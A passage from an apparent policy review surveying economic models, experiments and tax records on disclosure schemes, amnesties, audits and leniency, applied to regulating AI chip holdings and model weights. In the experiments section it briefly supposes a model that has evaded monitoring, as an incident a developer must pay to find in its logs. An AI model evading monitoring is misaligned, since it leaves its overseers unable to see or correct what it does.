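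| People on the list | Evaders who still disclose at the full fine | Average collected per evader at the full fine | At the reduced fine | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 honest, 50 evaders | 89% | $178,000 | $130,000 | Full fine |
| 80 honest, 20 evaders | 56% | $111,000 | $130,000 | Reduced fine |

When the list includes more honest people, evaders are harder to pick out and the discount becomes worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when evidence is easy to forge and evasion is attractive. Gould and Rablen therefore advise authorities to demand evidence that honest people can easily produce and evaders can't, and preferably to demand more of it from people with larger sums offshore.

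A chip regulator could copy this. Once it had a manufacturer's sales records, it could write to every buyer and ask where the chips were. A firm that had resold its chips would have an invoice and a buyer who could confirm the sale. A firm hiding them would have to fake both, and serial numbers would make that harder. The approach fails for copies of model weights, because no document shows that a developer has no further copies. A lying developer could produce evidence as good as an honest one's at no cost, so no discount could make telling the truth cheaper than lying.

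Gould and Rablen's model also gives firmer support to the worry about rewarding violators. In it, a disclosure scheme never reduces illegal offshore investment and sometimes increases it, partly because honest people have less to fear from audits, so more of them invest offshore and give evaders more cover. Revenue can fall if the authority seldom obtains a leak, because it loses tax from many new evaders and recovers it from few. This happens because the authority sets the discount after the evasion has taken place and ignores its effect on future evaders. An authority that could fix the discount before people decided whether to evade would never adopt a scheme that lowered its revenue. This favours writing the discount into law in advance over announcing one after each leak.

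### When everyone hides because everyone else does

So far, each firm's chance of being caught has not depended on what other firms do, which is unrealistic if inspectors are few. Suppose 1,000 firms file reports, 200 of them have small holdings, and the regulator can inspect 20 of the firms that claim to be small. The fine is $100, and a large firm would lose $5 by telling the truth. If the other large firms are honest, about 200 firms claim to be small, and each has a 10% chance of being inspected. At that rate, a large firm will tell the truth if doing so costs it less than about $11, so it reports honestly. If the other large firms all lie, all 1,000 firms claim to be small, the chance of inspection falls to 2%, and the limit falls to about $2, so it lies too. Either outcome can therefore persist under the same law and inspection budget.

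Bassetto and Phelan (2006), in *Tax Riots*, prove a result of this kind for a government that taxes households with high incomes to help those with low incomes. They assume that proof is one-sided, so a household can show that its income is high but not that it is low. The government chooses the best system of taxes and audits assuming that households will report truthfully, and truthful reporting is a stable outcome. When there are enough households, there is another stable outcome in which every household claims to be poor.

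Spreading audits more thinly contributes to this, but the proof holds without it. The best system also redistributes more heavily when more people claim to be poor, so each false claim makes the next one more attractive. Chip declarations don't have this effect unless the regulator moves money between firms according to what they report. Where the effect is absent, an inspection budget that grew with the number of low declarations would keep the chance of discovery constant and remove the bad outcome.

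The paper offers three remedies. One lets households that report a low income also raise a flag, which works as a bet that others are lying. Once any household raises a flag, the other households' taxes no longer depend on what they report, but the audits continue, so they risk being caught if they lie and gain nothing from it. This gets very close to the best outcome, but it requires households to predict one another's behaviour very precisely, which makes it impractical for a real tax office.

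A blunter remedy is to design the rules so that telling the truth is the better choice whatever others do. This needs no guesswork, but the government has to give up much of the redistribution it wanted, and nearly all of it when most people claim to be poor.

The third remedy is to choose the system whose worst outcome is least bad. How much the government must give up to do this depends on what it knows about the total. Suppose there are a million households, each with a known 50% chance of a low income. The probability that more than 50.2% of them have low incomes is only about one in 30,000. The government can therefore announce that, if more than 50.2% claim to be poor, it will confiscate the claimants' declared incomes and give the money to those who reported high incomes. If everybody is honest, this almost never happens, so the threat does almost no harm, but it strongly deters households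 from joining a mass lie. If the true share could be anything from none to all, the government can't tell a mass lie from a real rise in poverty, and it must give up much more to prevent mass lies.

A chip regulator is closer to the first case if it knows roughly how many chips the country has imported. It could then announce that it will triple inspections whenever declarations total less than, say, 90% of that figure. A regulator has no such figure for model weights.

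### The promise problem

A firm deciding whether to report also has to guess what the government will do with the report. With a 10% chance of discovery and a fine of $20,000 per chip, the firm with 3,000 hidden chips would report them if c were below about $2,220 per chip. Suppose c is $2,000, but the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that a later government will impose a cost of $20,000 on every chip it knows about. That adds $6,000 to c, so the firm hides the chips unless somebody pays it at least $5,200 per chip, or $15.6 million in all. Without a payment, a 2% chance of the later cost would be enough to make the firm hide them.

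*Markets as beneficial constraints on the government* (Bisin and Rampini, 2006) shows that this can happen under a well-meaning government. In the paper's main example, people earn high or low incomes that the government can't see, and then save for retirement. Once they have retired, such a government will share out their savings equally if it knows who has them. Everyone foresees this, so nobody wants to save, and the government has to force them to.

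If the government could commit to its policies in advance, it would do best to observe all savings. If it can't, everyone is better off when people can save in anonymous accounts, because the government can't act on what each person has saved. In this example, a government that can't commit provides no insurance against low income whether or not it sees the savings, so anonymity doesn't reduce insurance. In other versions, anonymity prevents some useful redistribution, so it helps only if the gain from undistorted saving is larger.

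The example covers only two periods, so the government has no chance to build a reputation. A real regulator deals with the same firms year after year and will want them to report again. Courts can also stop an agency from using a report in ways the law forbids, but they can't stop a legislature from changing the law, and firms with large holdings probably worry about that more. The surest protection is for the government never to collect what it might later misuse. A regulator that needs only a chip count could let an independent inspector confirm the number without passing on the addresses and customer names.

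Reporting schemes thus depend on a promise to be lenient and a threat to keep inspecting. Governments seem better at keeping the promise when it concerns a specific fine. Gould and Rablen take the many past disclosure schemes as evidence that tax authorities honour the penalty rates they announce. A promise that nobody will ever tax or restrict declared chips is far broader, and a firm would be right to trust it less.

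*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) models banks that could catch more money laundering by pooling their suspicions about customers. A bank that reports honestly may face more investigations, reveal information to rivals and annoy its customers, while all the banks share the benefit of its report. Each bank therefore has a reason to understate its suspicions.

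Their solution is to score each bank's reports once it is known which transactions were illegal, and to give accurate banks credit, for example through lower regulatory penalties. A bank states how likely it thinks a transaction is to be illegal, and its score is one minus the square of the error. If the bank believes the probability is 70%, reporting 70% scores 0.79 on average, which is the highest average score it can get, while reporting 56% scores 0.77. The regulator has to commit to the scoring rule before the banks report. It also has to score harmless transactions as well as criminal ones, because a bank that earned credit only for confirmed crimes would do best to report every transaction as a crime.

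The evidence that mandates backfire is weaker than the title suggests. Ni and colleagues show that voluntary sharing without incentives can be worse than no sharing when competition is intense, because distorted reports spoil the joint analysis while the costs remain. For mandatory sharing, they prove only that it is worse than their own scoring scheme when competition is strong enough. They also assume that banks obey the mandate truthfully, so the model can't be used to estimate how much banks would hide. In simulations, mandatory sharing achieves 56% of the best possible welfare, no sharing 54% and the scoring scheme 87%. However, the benchmark transactions are synthetic, and the theoretical ranking rests on assumptions about how competition distorts reports.

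Scoring also requires that the truth comes out regardless of what the bank reported. Police and auditors can uncover it in money laundering cases. Scoring might work for AI developers' forecasts of what a model can do, since outsiders can later test the model. It won't work for an incident that only the developer's own logs record, because if the developer keeps quiet, there is no outcome to score.

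### Holders who prefer doubt

In all these models, a firm with nothing to hide would be glad to prove it, but some governments in that position would not. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections by a large one. If it refuses, the large power can't be sure it is unarmed, and this doubt gives the small power some of the protection a weapon would. Ambiguity therefore makes the small power less likely to build the weapon, although the uncertainty itself harms the large power.

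The following figures are illustrative and don't come from their paper. An attack would cost the small power 100, and building a weapon would cost it 20.

| What the large power believes | Chance of attack | Expected loss from attack | Cost of weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The small power is unarmed | 50% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| It may be armed, but it isn't | 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| It is armed | 5% | 5 | 20 | 25 |

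The unarmed state does best by refusing inspections. If the large power could force inspections on it, only the first and last rows would remain, and the state would build the weapon. The doubt can last only if some states in this position are armed, perhaps because they can build the weapon more cheaply.

The same figures show when paying a state to disarm would work. If a state gives up its weapon and proves it has no others, its expected loss rises from 5 to 50, so it will want at least 45. Once paid, it could build another weapon for 20 and cut its expected loss by 45, so the payer would have to spread the payments over time and stop them if the state rearmed. If some doubt remains, as it would after the state destroyed one weapon in front of inspectors, the loss rises only from 5 to 20. A payment of 15 is then enough, and the state has no reason to rebuild, since a new weapon would cost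 20 and save it 15. Any payment below 20 also avoids rewarding states that build weapons in order to sell them.

Inspections can also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state will accept monitoring only if it can show compliance without exposing the state to attack. Often no arrangement can do this, because an inspector who can confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns where its defences are weak. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

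This trade-off applies to AI firms almost unchanged. A visit to count chips may also reveal how a firm connects them, who rents them and how it guards the building. A search for copies of model weights would need access to the systems a thief would most want to enter. Both raise c, even for a firm that is hiding nothing. An inspector who reports only a total to the regulator, or a check that reads serial numbers without access to the machines' contents, would reduce c somewhat.

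The argument that holders gain from doubt applies less well to firms than to states. A firm doesn't risk invasion if it is known to have few chips, and it can turn to the police and the courts for protection, as a state can't. A government can also fine a firm, and the firm's employees can resign and talk, so the threat behind an inspection is stronger than it is between governments. A firm may still want its rivals and investors to believe that it has more computing power than it does, and the regulator to believe that it has less. This conflict helps the regulator, because a firm that tells investors it has 10,000 chips will find it hard to explain why it declared 7,000.

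## Experiments on reporting and reward

A laboratory is a good place to test these models because the experimenter sets the fine and the chance of detection and can see everything the subjects hide. But the subjects are usually students playing for small sums, so field experiments are a useful check.

### Rewards for betraying a cartel

In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) used a laboratory experiment to compare three ways of fighting cartels, which are groups of firms that secretly agree on prices. Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how many cartels exist, so a rise in reports could mean that a policy is working or that there are more cartels.

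The 390 subjects, in Stockholm and Rome, played in pairs as rival firms and earned about €25 on average. Each player chose a price from 0 to 12. If each pursued their own interest, both would charge 3 and earn 100 points each. If both charged 9, they would earn 180 each, but if one charged 7 instead, that player would earn 296 and the other 20. A pair could agree to discuss prices before choosing them, which counted as forming a cartel, but they didn't have to charge the price they agreed on.

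The main comparison was between four sets of rules:

- **No law.** Cartels were legal.
- **Fines only.** Each period the authority had a 10% chance of detecting a cartel, and each member then paid 200 points. A player could report the cartel but still paid the fine.
- **Leniency.** A player who reported alone paid nothing, and the partner paid 200. If both reported, each paid 100.
- **Reward.** A player who reported alone also received the partner's 200 points.

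| | No law | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average per period | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels reported, per period | n/a | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Leniency cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with fines alone, and reports rose more than fivefold. But customers would have paid about the same as with no law, because the cartels that survived were better at keeping prices high. Only the reward brought prices significantly below the no-law level. A regulator could therefore receive many more reports without reducing harm.

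The reward also led players to commit some of the offences they reported. They tried to form cartels in 48% of the periods when they could, compared with 38% under leniency. Players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in their first period. Bigoni and colleagues explain that most of the players who reported had lured a partner into an agreement so they could undercut the agreed price, report the cartel and collect the reward. The reward of 200 points was above the ceiling on payments because it was more than it cost to create a new cartel to report. No pair took turns reporting and collecting, but players could exchange only proposed prices, so they had no easy way to arrange it.

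Under fines alone, players reported partners who had broken the cartel agreement in 29% of cases, even though reporting cost them 200 points. The threat of being reported helped hold cartels together. The average cartel price was 3.6 in a version run in Rome without the option to report, compared with 5.0 with it. Players who would never meet the same partner again were no less willing to report, which suggests that players reported out of anger rather than as a strategy. An employee who feels wronged might likewise report a firm without any reward.

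The reward result comes from only 48 players in two sessions. An earlier experiment by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, in which groups of three played the game once, found that rewards added no deterrence. Bigoni and colleagues think repetition explains the difference, which is plausible because their players had time to learn that partners would betray them. Cartel members can also report each other, while a firm hiding chips has no partner to report it, though its employees and landlord may know about the chips. The experiment is therefore better evidence for paying informants than for paying the firm.

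### Reporting one's own accidents

In another laboratory study, subjects had to decide whether to report themselves. In *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, Murphy and Stranlund (2005) had 180 students at the University of Massachusetts choose how much care to take against an accident. The students could set its probability from 5% to 95%, but lowering it reduced their earnings. An inspector then had a 60% chance of auditing each student and fined them $2.50 for any accident, so the expected fine for an accident was $1.50.

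All the students played this version first. In six other versions, they could commit to reporting any accident in return for a smaller but certain fine. In three of these, students also had to pay 20 cents to find out whether they had had an accident, and they couldn't report one if they didn't pay. The table gives the estimated results for all 180 students.

| Fine for those who report | Students who would report | Accidents | Accidents the regulator learns of | Audits needed |
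|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to report | n/a | 92 | 55 | 108 |
| $2.35 | 38 | 83 | 58 | 96 |
| $1.50 | 79 | 91 | 72 | 82 |
| $0.97 | 117 | 112 | 98 | 61 |
| $1.50, plus 20 cents to find out | 66 | 86 | 67 | 86 |
| $0.97, plus 20 cents to find out | 94 | 99 | 83 | 73 |
| $0.60, plus 20 cents to find out | 134 | 119 | 109 | 51 |

When the fine for reporting an accident equalled the expected fine for not reporting it, at $1.50, the results matched Kaplow and Shavell's theory of discounts well. The number of accidents barely changed, the regulator learned of 17 more of them, and it needed 26 fewer audits. Lowering the fine for reporting to 97 cents led to more reports but also about 20 more accidents, because the students who planned to report took less care.

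Some students did not switch at the calculated threshold. At $2.35, reporting was a bad deal on average, but 38 students chose it, perhaps because they disliked risk. At 97 cents it was a good deal, but 63 still refused. A regulator that sets a payment or discount exactly at the calculated threshold should therefore expect many firms to stay silent.

With the fine at 97 cents, the 20-cent charge cut the number who would report from 117 to 94, a surprisingly large effect. Searching logs for signs that a model has evaded monitoring costs an AI developer far more than this, relative to what it saves by reporting. If the developer must first pay to discover the incident, a discount on the fine may do little to encourage reporting, and a rule that requires monitoring could help more.

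The experiment has some weaknesses as a guide to AI firms. Few regulators can match its 60% chance of an audit. The students also committed themselves before they knew whether an accident had happened, while a developer decides after the incident, with legal advice. And the students didn't risk their secrets or reputations by disclosing.

### Amnesties with and without a threat

Unlike a standing discount, an amnesty is offered once, and people may wait for the next one. Alm, McKee and Beck (1990), in *Amazing Grace*, tested this on economics students in Colorado. Fonseca and Myles report in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance* that the students received an income each round, chose how much to declare and paid 30% tax on that amount. They faced a 4% chance of an audit and a fine of twice the unpaid tax. The experimenters doubled the money collected and shared it among the group. Some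 groups had an amnesty after round 13, and some had tougher audits and fines from then on.

| What happened after round 13 | Income declared before | Income declared after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 59% |
| Surprise amnesty | 52% | 45% |
| Tougher enforcement | 52% | 55% |
| Surprise amnesty and tougher enforcement | 58% | 69% |

An amnesty alone reduced later honesty, while an amnesty with tougher enforcement was followed by the largest improvement. But that second group was already declaring more before the amnesty, so part of its lead over the others was not due to the policy.

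Fonseca and Myles also report that students declared less beforehand when they expected an amnesty, but the averages give this little support. The three groups told in advance about an amnesty declared 54% of their income in the first 13 rounds, the same as the four groups that were not told. After that, the group promised an amnesty that never came declared only 40%, the lowest of any group. Promising an amnesty and then not holding it may be worse for compliance than holding one.

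A much larger experiment took place during the Dominican Republic's 2020 tax amnesty. Gil, Holz and colleagues worked with the tax authority to send different messages, at random, to about 125,000 firms and individuals who together owed $5.2 billion (*Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, 2023). Taxpayers could settle known debts for 70% of their value. To settle debts the authority didn't know about, they paid 3.5% of their average declared revenue, however much they had hidden. That offer was most generous to those hiding the most, whereas a fixed payment per unit appeals most to those with little to lose.

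Among taxpayers who received no message, 18% joined the amnesty and about 9% paid more than their known debt. The researchers treat the excess as payment for hidden debt. The other groups each received one of four messages: a reminder, a reminder with an appeal to help during the pandemic, a warning that there would be no further amnesty, or a warning that evaders could go to prison. All four messages made people more likely to pay, but only the prison warning raised the average amount. The most effective message raised payments of known debt by 25% and of hidden debt by 48%.

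This agrees with the laboratory result that leniency works better alongside a threat. The experiment doesn't settle whether amnesties reduce later honesty. Gil and colleagues find no change in the following year's taxes, but that estimate is imprecise. The comparison group could also use the amnesty, so the experiment tests only the messages.

### Who chooses the auditor, and whom to audit

The threat of detection depends on honest inspectors, but in many industries the inspected firm hires them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to submit yearly audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement.

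The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also polluted less, presumably because a bad reading now reached the regulator.

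This experiment is the best evidence on who should pay an auditor, and it suggests a risk for Illinois, where large AI developers will hire their own auditors from 2028. A state could instead charge developers a fee, assign the auditors itself and pay them from the proceeds. But the experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much came from the repeat measurements. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions than a judgement about a model's safety. Even an honest auditor would miss any chips the firm hid, because the auditor would count only the 7,000 it showed.

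An outside estimate can help a regulator decide where to send auditors. In a 1991 experiment by Collins and Plumlee, which Fonseca and Myles describe, 120 students earned money by decoding letters and then reported their income for tax. Some faced random audits at a rate of one in five. For others, the experimenters estimated each student's income from a practice round and used the estimate to choose whom to audit, with no more audits overall. These students hid less income than those facing random audits. A chip regulator could likewise compare each firm's declaration with its electricity use or purchases.

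Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, addressed the problem that threats become less credible when a tax office makes too many of them. An office that can pursue only 20 debtors does better to threaten 20 than 1,000, because each of the 20 knows the office can carry out its threat. As debtors pay, the same small staff can move on to others on the list.

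*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* tested a way to collect tax debts with limited enforcement, using more than 13,000 property taxpayers in a district of Lima. The tax office ranked debtors by how much money it could expect to collect for a given effort, then sent threats in small batches. The estimates suggest that this method raises more revenue from the same amount of enforcement. It offers a practical way out of the trap in which everyone hides because everyone else does, but the Lima office already knew who owed what. A chip regulator could use the method to pursue firms whose chip counts fall short of sales records, but not to find chips missing from every record.

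### Creating a second record, and checking only one line

Some governments use receipt lotteries to get customers to create the missing record of a sale. A customer who asks for an official receipt gets a chance to win a prize, and the receipt makes the sale visible to the tax office. Wan (2006), in *The Incentive to Declare Taxes and Tax Revenue*, studied such a scheme in 37 districts of Beijing and Tianjin between 1998 and 2003, and found that it significantly raised business tax revenue and the growth of total tax revenue. The study compared districts over time rather than assigning the lottery to districts at random, so its evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

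A modest reward for reporting a sale would probably fail for AI chips, because the buyer and seller could strike a deal not to report it. Suppose a restaurant saves $5 in tax by leaving a meal off its books, and the lottery ticket that comes with the receipt is worth $3 to the customer. The restaurant could offer $4 off the bill for not taking a receipt, and both would gain. Restaurants seldom haggle this way, and many customers value a lottery ticket at more than its average payout. But two companies negotiating a chip contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have a strong reason to bargain.

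Even a good second record may not be enough to make firms report accurately. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2015) studied a natural experiment in Ecuador, where the tax authority told almost 8,000 firms that other sources showed more revenue than they had declared and asked them to file corrected returns. Many firms ignored the request. Those that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents on average for each dollar of the gap, but they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

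At these averages, a firm caught hiding $100,000 of revenue would add $93,000 to its reported revenue and about $89,300 to its reported costs. Its taxable profit would rise by only $3,700, so the authority would collect almost no extra tax despite having checked the firm's revenue successfully.

These costs look more like an attempt to cancel out the extra revenue than a correction of the accounts. Carrillo and colleagues found that firms tended to add costs on lines that were hard to check, such as "other administrative costs". The extra costs also closely tracked the extra revenue, and the profit rate they implied was unrelated to the rate the firm had reported before. Some of the costs may still have been real, since a firm that hides sales might also hide what it spent to make them.

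The same could happen with chips. If sales records exposed the firm that declared only 7,000 of its 10,000 chips, it could admit to buying all 10,000 but falsely claim to have resold 2,000 and scrapped 1,000. Its reported purchases would then be correct, but 3,000 chips would still be hidden. A regulator that checks purchases must also check resales and scrapping. It could reject deductions it can't check, though this would hurt honest firms that have lost their paperwork.

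### From students and small firms to very large ones

Students are probably more honest in these games than a company would be. Fonseca and Myles describe an experiment by Baldry in which some players made a tax decision and others took a gamble with the same payoffs. Every player in the gamble bet the maximum every time, while players in the tax version declared everything in about a third of cases and nothing in only 40 of 104. A large firm's lawyers may treat a fine more like the gamble, although the managers who sign the report have scruples and careers of their own. The share of students who report at a given fine therefore probably overstates the share of firms that would.

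The Dominican experiment better shows how responses vary with firm size because it included the country's largest tax debtors. In the group that received no message, 45% of taxpayers in the largest size class joined the amnesty, against 15% of those with at most one employee. Larger firms also reacted more strongly to the messages. But the largest class began at 17 employees, and the experiment gave firms no way to change the rules. A big AI developer can challenge a penalty in court or lobby for a lower one. The industry has had the chance to lobby in New York, where the maximum fines fell by 90% before the law took effect.

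The average response also matters less when there are only a few firms. In the Dominican Republic, the top 1% of taxpayers by number of employees owed 87% of all known debt. If computing power is similarly concentrated, a policy that gets nine out of ten developers to disclose could still leave most of the chips undisclosed. Experiments on students or small firms cannot show what the remaining developer would do.

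The Ecuadorian result is the most likely to hold for large firms, because it depends on bookkeeping rather than on honesty or anger. A company with hundreds of subsidiaries has better accountants than a small firm in Ecuador and more unchecked lines for them to use.

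## Official records: taxes and amnesties for hidden wealth and pollution

Offshore bank accounts are among the best-documented forms of wealth that governments want to tax but cannot see. Their owners are rich and well advised, so their behavior is a better guide to how large firms act than the behavior of students is. For decades, banks in countries such as Switzerland and Panama kept their customers' names secret, and a tax office usually learned of an account only if the owner declared it. Since about 2008, many governments have offered reduced penalties to owners who come forward, while also making owners easier to find. Researchers have used tax records to track who came forward.

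### What Colombians did when the state taxed their wealth

Colombia brought back a yearly wealth tax in 2002. Taxpayers list their own assets and debts, and the rate jumps at fixed thresholds. In 2010, someone who declared just under 1 billion pesos (about $520,000) owed nothing, while someone who declared one peso more owed 1% of all their taxable wealth, or about $5,200.

*Can Wealth Taxation Work in Developing Countries?* (Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha, 2019) compared tax returns from before and after the thresholds existed. Once the tax applied, taxpayers clustered just below the thresholds, and the wealthiest of those who moved there reported 21% less wealth than they otherwise would have. Banks report deposits and mortgages to the Colombian tax office, so taxpayers misreported items that nobody else reported, inventing other debts and leaving out business assets, much as the Ecuadorian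 firms added costs that were hard to check.

The tax still raised money. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha estimate that these responses cost the government at most a fifth of the extra revenue in the short run. A tax can work fairly well when third parties report much of what people own, even if the rest is easy to hide.

The very rich could also move assets abroad. The Panama Papers, files leaked in 2016 from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, show when each client set up an offshore company or foundation. The number that Colombians set up each year rose tenfold between 2002 and 2015, with especially large rises when the top tax rate went up. The firm may just have been marketing itself harder in Colombia, and owning such a company is legal if the owner declares it. But owners reported 10.9% less in assets in the year they set one up, which marketing doesn't explain.

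### Three offers to come forward

Colombia later invited people to disclose their hidden wealth, as the United States and Norway did. Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues studied the American programmes (*Taxing Hidden Wealth*, 2019), and Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues studied the Norwegian one (*Tax evasion and tax avoidance*, 2022).

| | United States, from 2009 | Colombia, 2015–2017 | Norway, no closing date |
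|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosing | Six years of unpaid tax with interest, plus 20% of that tax and 20% of the assets (2009 terms) | 10%, 11.5% or 13% of the assets, rising each year; past tax forgiven | Up to ten years of unpaid tax; no penalty |
| Cost if caught | For wilful concealment, the greater of $100,000 or half the account, per violation; possible prosecution | After 2018, 200% of the tax owed; possible prison | Unpaid tax plus up to 60% of it; prison in the worst cases |
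| Disclosures | 45,000 by 2014 | 11,927 people | About 1,500 people, 2008–2016 |
| Money collected | $6.5 billion in tax and penalties | $647 million in penalties | About $250 million in back taxes |

Norway is the simplest case for separating the effect of an amnesty from the effect of the fear of being found, because the amnesty came first. Few people used it before 2008, while the authorities could barely detect foreign accounts. Norway then signed treaties with Jersey, the Cayman Islands, Luxembourg and Switzerland that let it request information about individual suspects, and a first wave of people came forward. A second wave followed in 2013, when many countries agreed to exchange bank information automatically.

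The size of the penalty helps explain why a penalty-free offer attracted so few people at first. Someone who owes $100,000 in back tax would pay $100,000 by disclosing and up to $160,000 if caught. On money alone, hiding is cheaper unless the chance of being caught is above 62.5%. The first treaties surely didn't raise it that far, so fear of prison or public exposure must have mattered too. Alstadsæter and colleagues note that leaks of bank data may have increased that fear, as may a 2007 scandal in which the mayor of Oslo resigned over allegations about Swiss accounts.

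The Panama Papers leak came halfway through Colombia's disclosure period. Everyone had the same offer, but the leak named only some people. Londoño-Vélez and Ávila-Mahecha compared wealth-tax payers who were named with those who were not, before and after the leak. Being named raised the probability of disclosing by 27 percentage points, about nine times the comparison group's earlier rate. The tax authority also contacted the people named and asked them for documents, so this figure measures the combined effect of the leak and the follow-up.

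Johannesen and colleagues say their American study measures the offer and the threat together, so it can't separate them. In 2008 a federal judge let the tax authority, the IRS, demand the names of American customers from the Swiss bank UBS. The bank had 52,000 such customers and revealed 4,450 of them under a 2009 settlement. The first disclosure programme opened in March 2009.

Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them each year. About 40,000 US residents a year did so for the first time from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did in 2009. The researchers estimate that the crackdown led people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Of the 50,000 extra people in 2009, only about 15,000 entered the programme. The other 35,000 started reporting their accounts without admitting that they had hidden them, which the researchers call "quiet disclosure".

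Some of these people had done nothing worse than miss a form. The IRS told anyone who had paid their taxes but hadn't known about the form to file it late and stay out of the programme. But several patterns suggest that many had been evading tax:

- First-time reports from US residents with accounts in tax havens rose by 200%, compared with 65% for residents with accounts elsewhere.
- Americans living abroad, who have an ordinary reason to hold a foreign account, reported at about the same rate as before.
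- After people first reported an account, the investment income on their tax returns went up, and the extra income didn't appear in reports from American banks.

Quiet disclosure was risky but often reasonable. For someone with $1 million in an account, joining the programme cost $200,000 on top of the back tax. Disclosing quietly carried no penalty unless the IRS looked into earlier years, when the penalty could in principle reach $500,000 for each year missed. Leaving aside back taxes and prison, the programme was cheaper for someone who had missed six years only if the chance of such an inquiry was above about 7%. People with large accounts or accounts in Switzerland, who faced more risk, were more likely to join.

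A government that mainly wants to know what exists gains almost as much from a quiet disclosure as from a formal one. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the crackdown raised $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year in extra tax. Most of this came from people who never entered the programme, so fear of detection appears to have produced most of the gain in the United States. How much the programmes added is still unclear, because none of the three countries tried the same crackdown without one.

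### When banks report every account

The early treaties were weak because a tax office had to know whom to ask about. They typically ban "fishing expeditions" and depend on the haven's cooperation (Bethmann and Kvasnicka, 2026). The United States went further in 2010 with a law under which foreign banks report all accounts that belong to American taxpayers. More than 100 governments now exchange such information automatically. Banks identify the foreigners who own their accounts, and the owners' home tax offices receive the balances and income.

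The response was large even in Switzerland, where the government had an amnesty for its own residents. The latest estimate, from *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (Baselgia, 2025), is that the exchange prompted 107,000 taxpayers, 2% of the total, to disclose 42.3 billion francs. That is more than 6% of GDP, or about 395,000 francs per participant. Their reported wealth rose by about half, and the increase lasted.

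These figures cover people who already had hidden accounts, but a government also needs to know whether others are opening new ones. *Global financial transparency and offshore wealth accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) examined this using records of every transfer between Norwegian and foreign bank accounts. It compared 2006–2012 with 2013–2019, the period after the leading economies had committed to automatic exchange.

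Before 2013, a household that moved from the middle of the wealth distribution to the top 0.1% became about 30 times more likely to send a large sum to a tax haven in a given year, compared with about three times more likely after 2013. The purpose of the transfers also seems to have changed. Before 2013, households paid about 7% less tax after sending a large sum to a haven, and their reported financial wealth fell by about 19%. After 2013, both falls were below 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

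Some account owners avoided the new rules. When treaties required havens to share information only on request, they moved deposits to havens that hadn't signed, or put them in the name of an anonymous company. After automatic exchange began, some bought property or art, which the banks' reports don't cover. Alstadsæter and colleagues argue that their data would pick up such purchases, because they count transfers to havens whatever the money buys. But they leave Britain and the United Arab Emirates out of both their list of havens and their comparison group, so money that a Norwegian sent directly to London or Dubai to buy a flat would appear in neither group.

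They also checked whether the rich had begun using holding companies to disguise the transfers. Households that became rich were more likely to own such a company after 2013 than before, but less likely to send money to a haven through one. These households may have used the companies for legal tax planning, since holding companies let owners postpone tax on dividends.

Information about foreign accounts is of limited use if nobody compares it with tax returns. Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen (2026), in *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries?*, studied more than a million foreign accounts held by South Africans. The foreign investment income they declared doubled from about $200 million to $400 million a year around 2016–2017, when the exchange began. But banks were reporting about $800 million, so half of the income the tax office had been told about was missing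 from tax returns.

The audit records suggest why. Among otherwise similar taxpayers, about 10% had their returns corrected after an audit, and leaving out foreign income raised this by only about one percentage point. If that extra point is treated as the probability of detection, the fine would have to be 99 times the tax to make disclosure worthwhile, even if disclosure had no other cost. The risk was much higher for people with very large foreign incomes, and they were the ones who responded. The number declaring more than $100,000 nearly tripled between 2015 and 2017, while the number declaring smaller amounts barely changed. A chip regulator with the manufacturer's sales records could make the same mistake if it never matched them with firms' declarations.

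### Waiting for a better offer

Governments that hold one amnesty often hold another. People who expect this have a reason to wait, and may even hide more in the meantime. Johannesen and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Dominika Langenmayr, who found that American-owned deposits in offshore centres rose in 2009 relative to a comparison group. She took this to mean that the disclosure programme was associated with more evasion.

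The United States ran three programmes, which opened in 2009, 2011 and 2012. The first drew about 15,000 of the 45,000 disclosures made by 2014, so about two-thirds came later. Each new programme raised the main penalty, which should have discouraged waiting, but also introduced lower penalties and a simpler process for less serious cases. Someone with a large secret account therefore faced a higher penalty for waiting, but someone with a minor lapse could get easier terms. The government later applied those terms to some people who had already paid under the first programme, so that they were not penalised for coming forward early.

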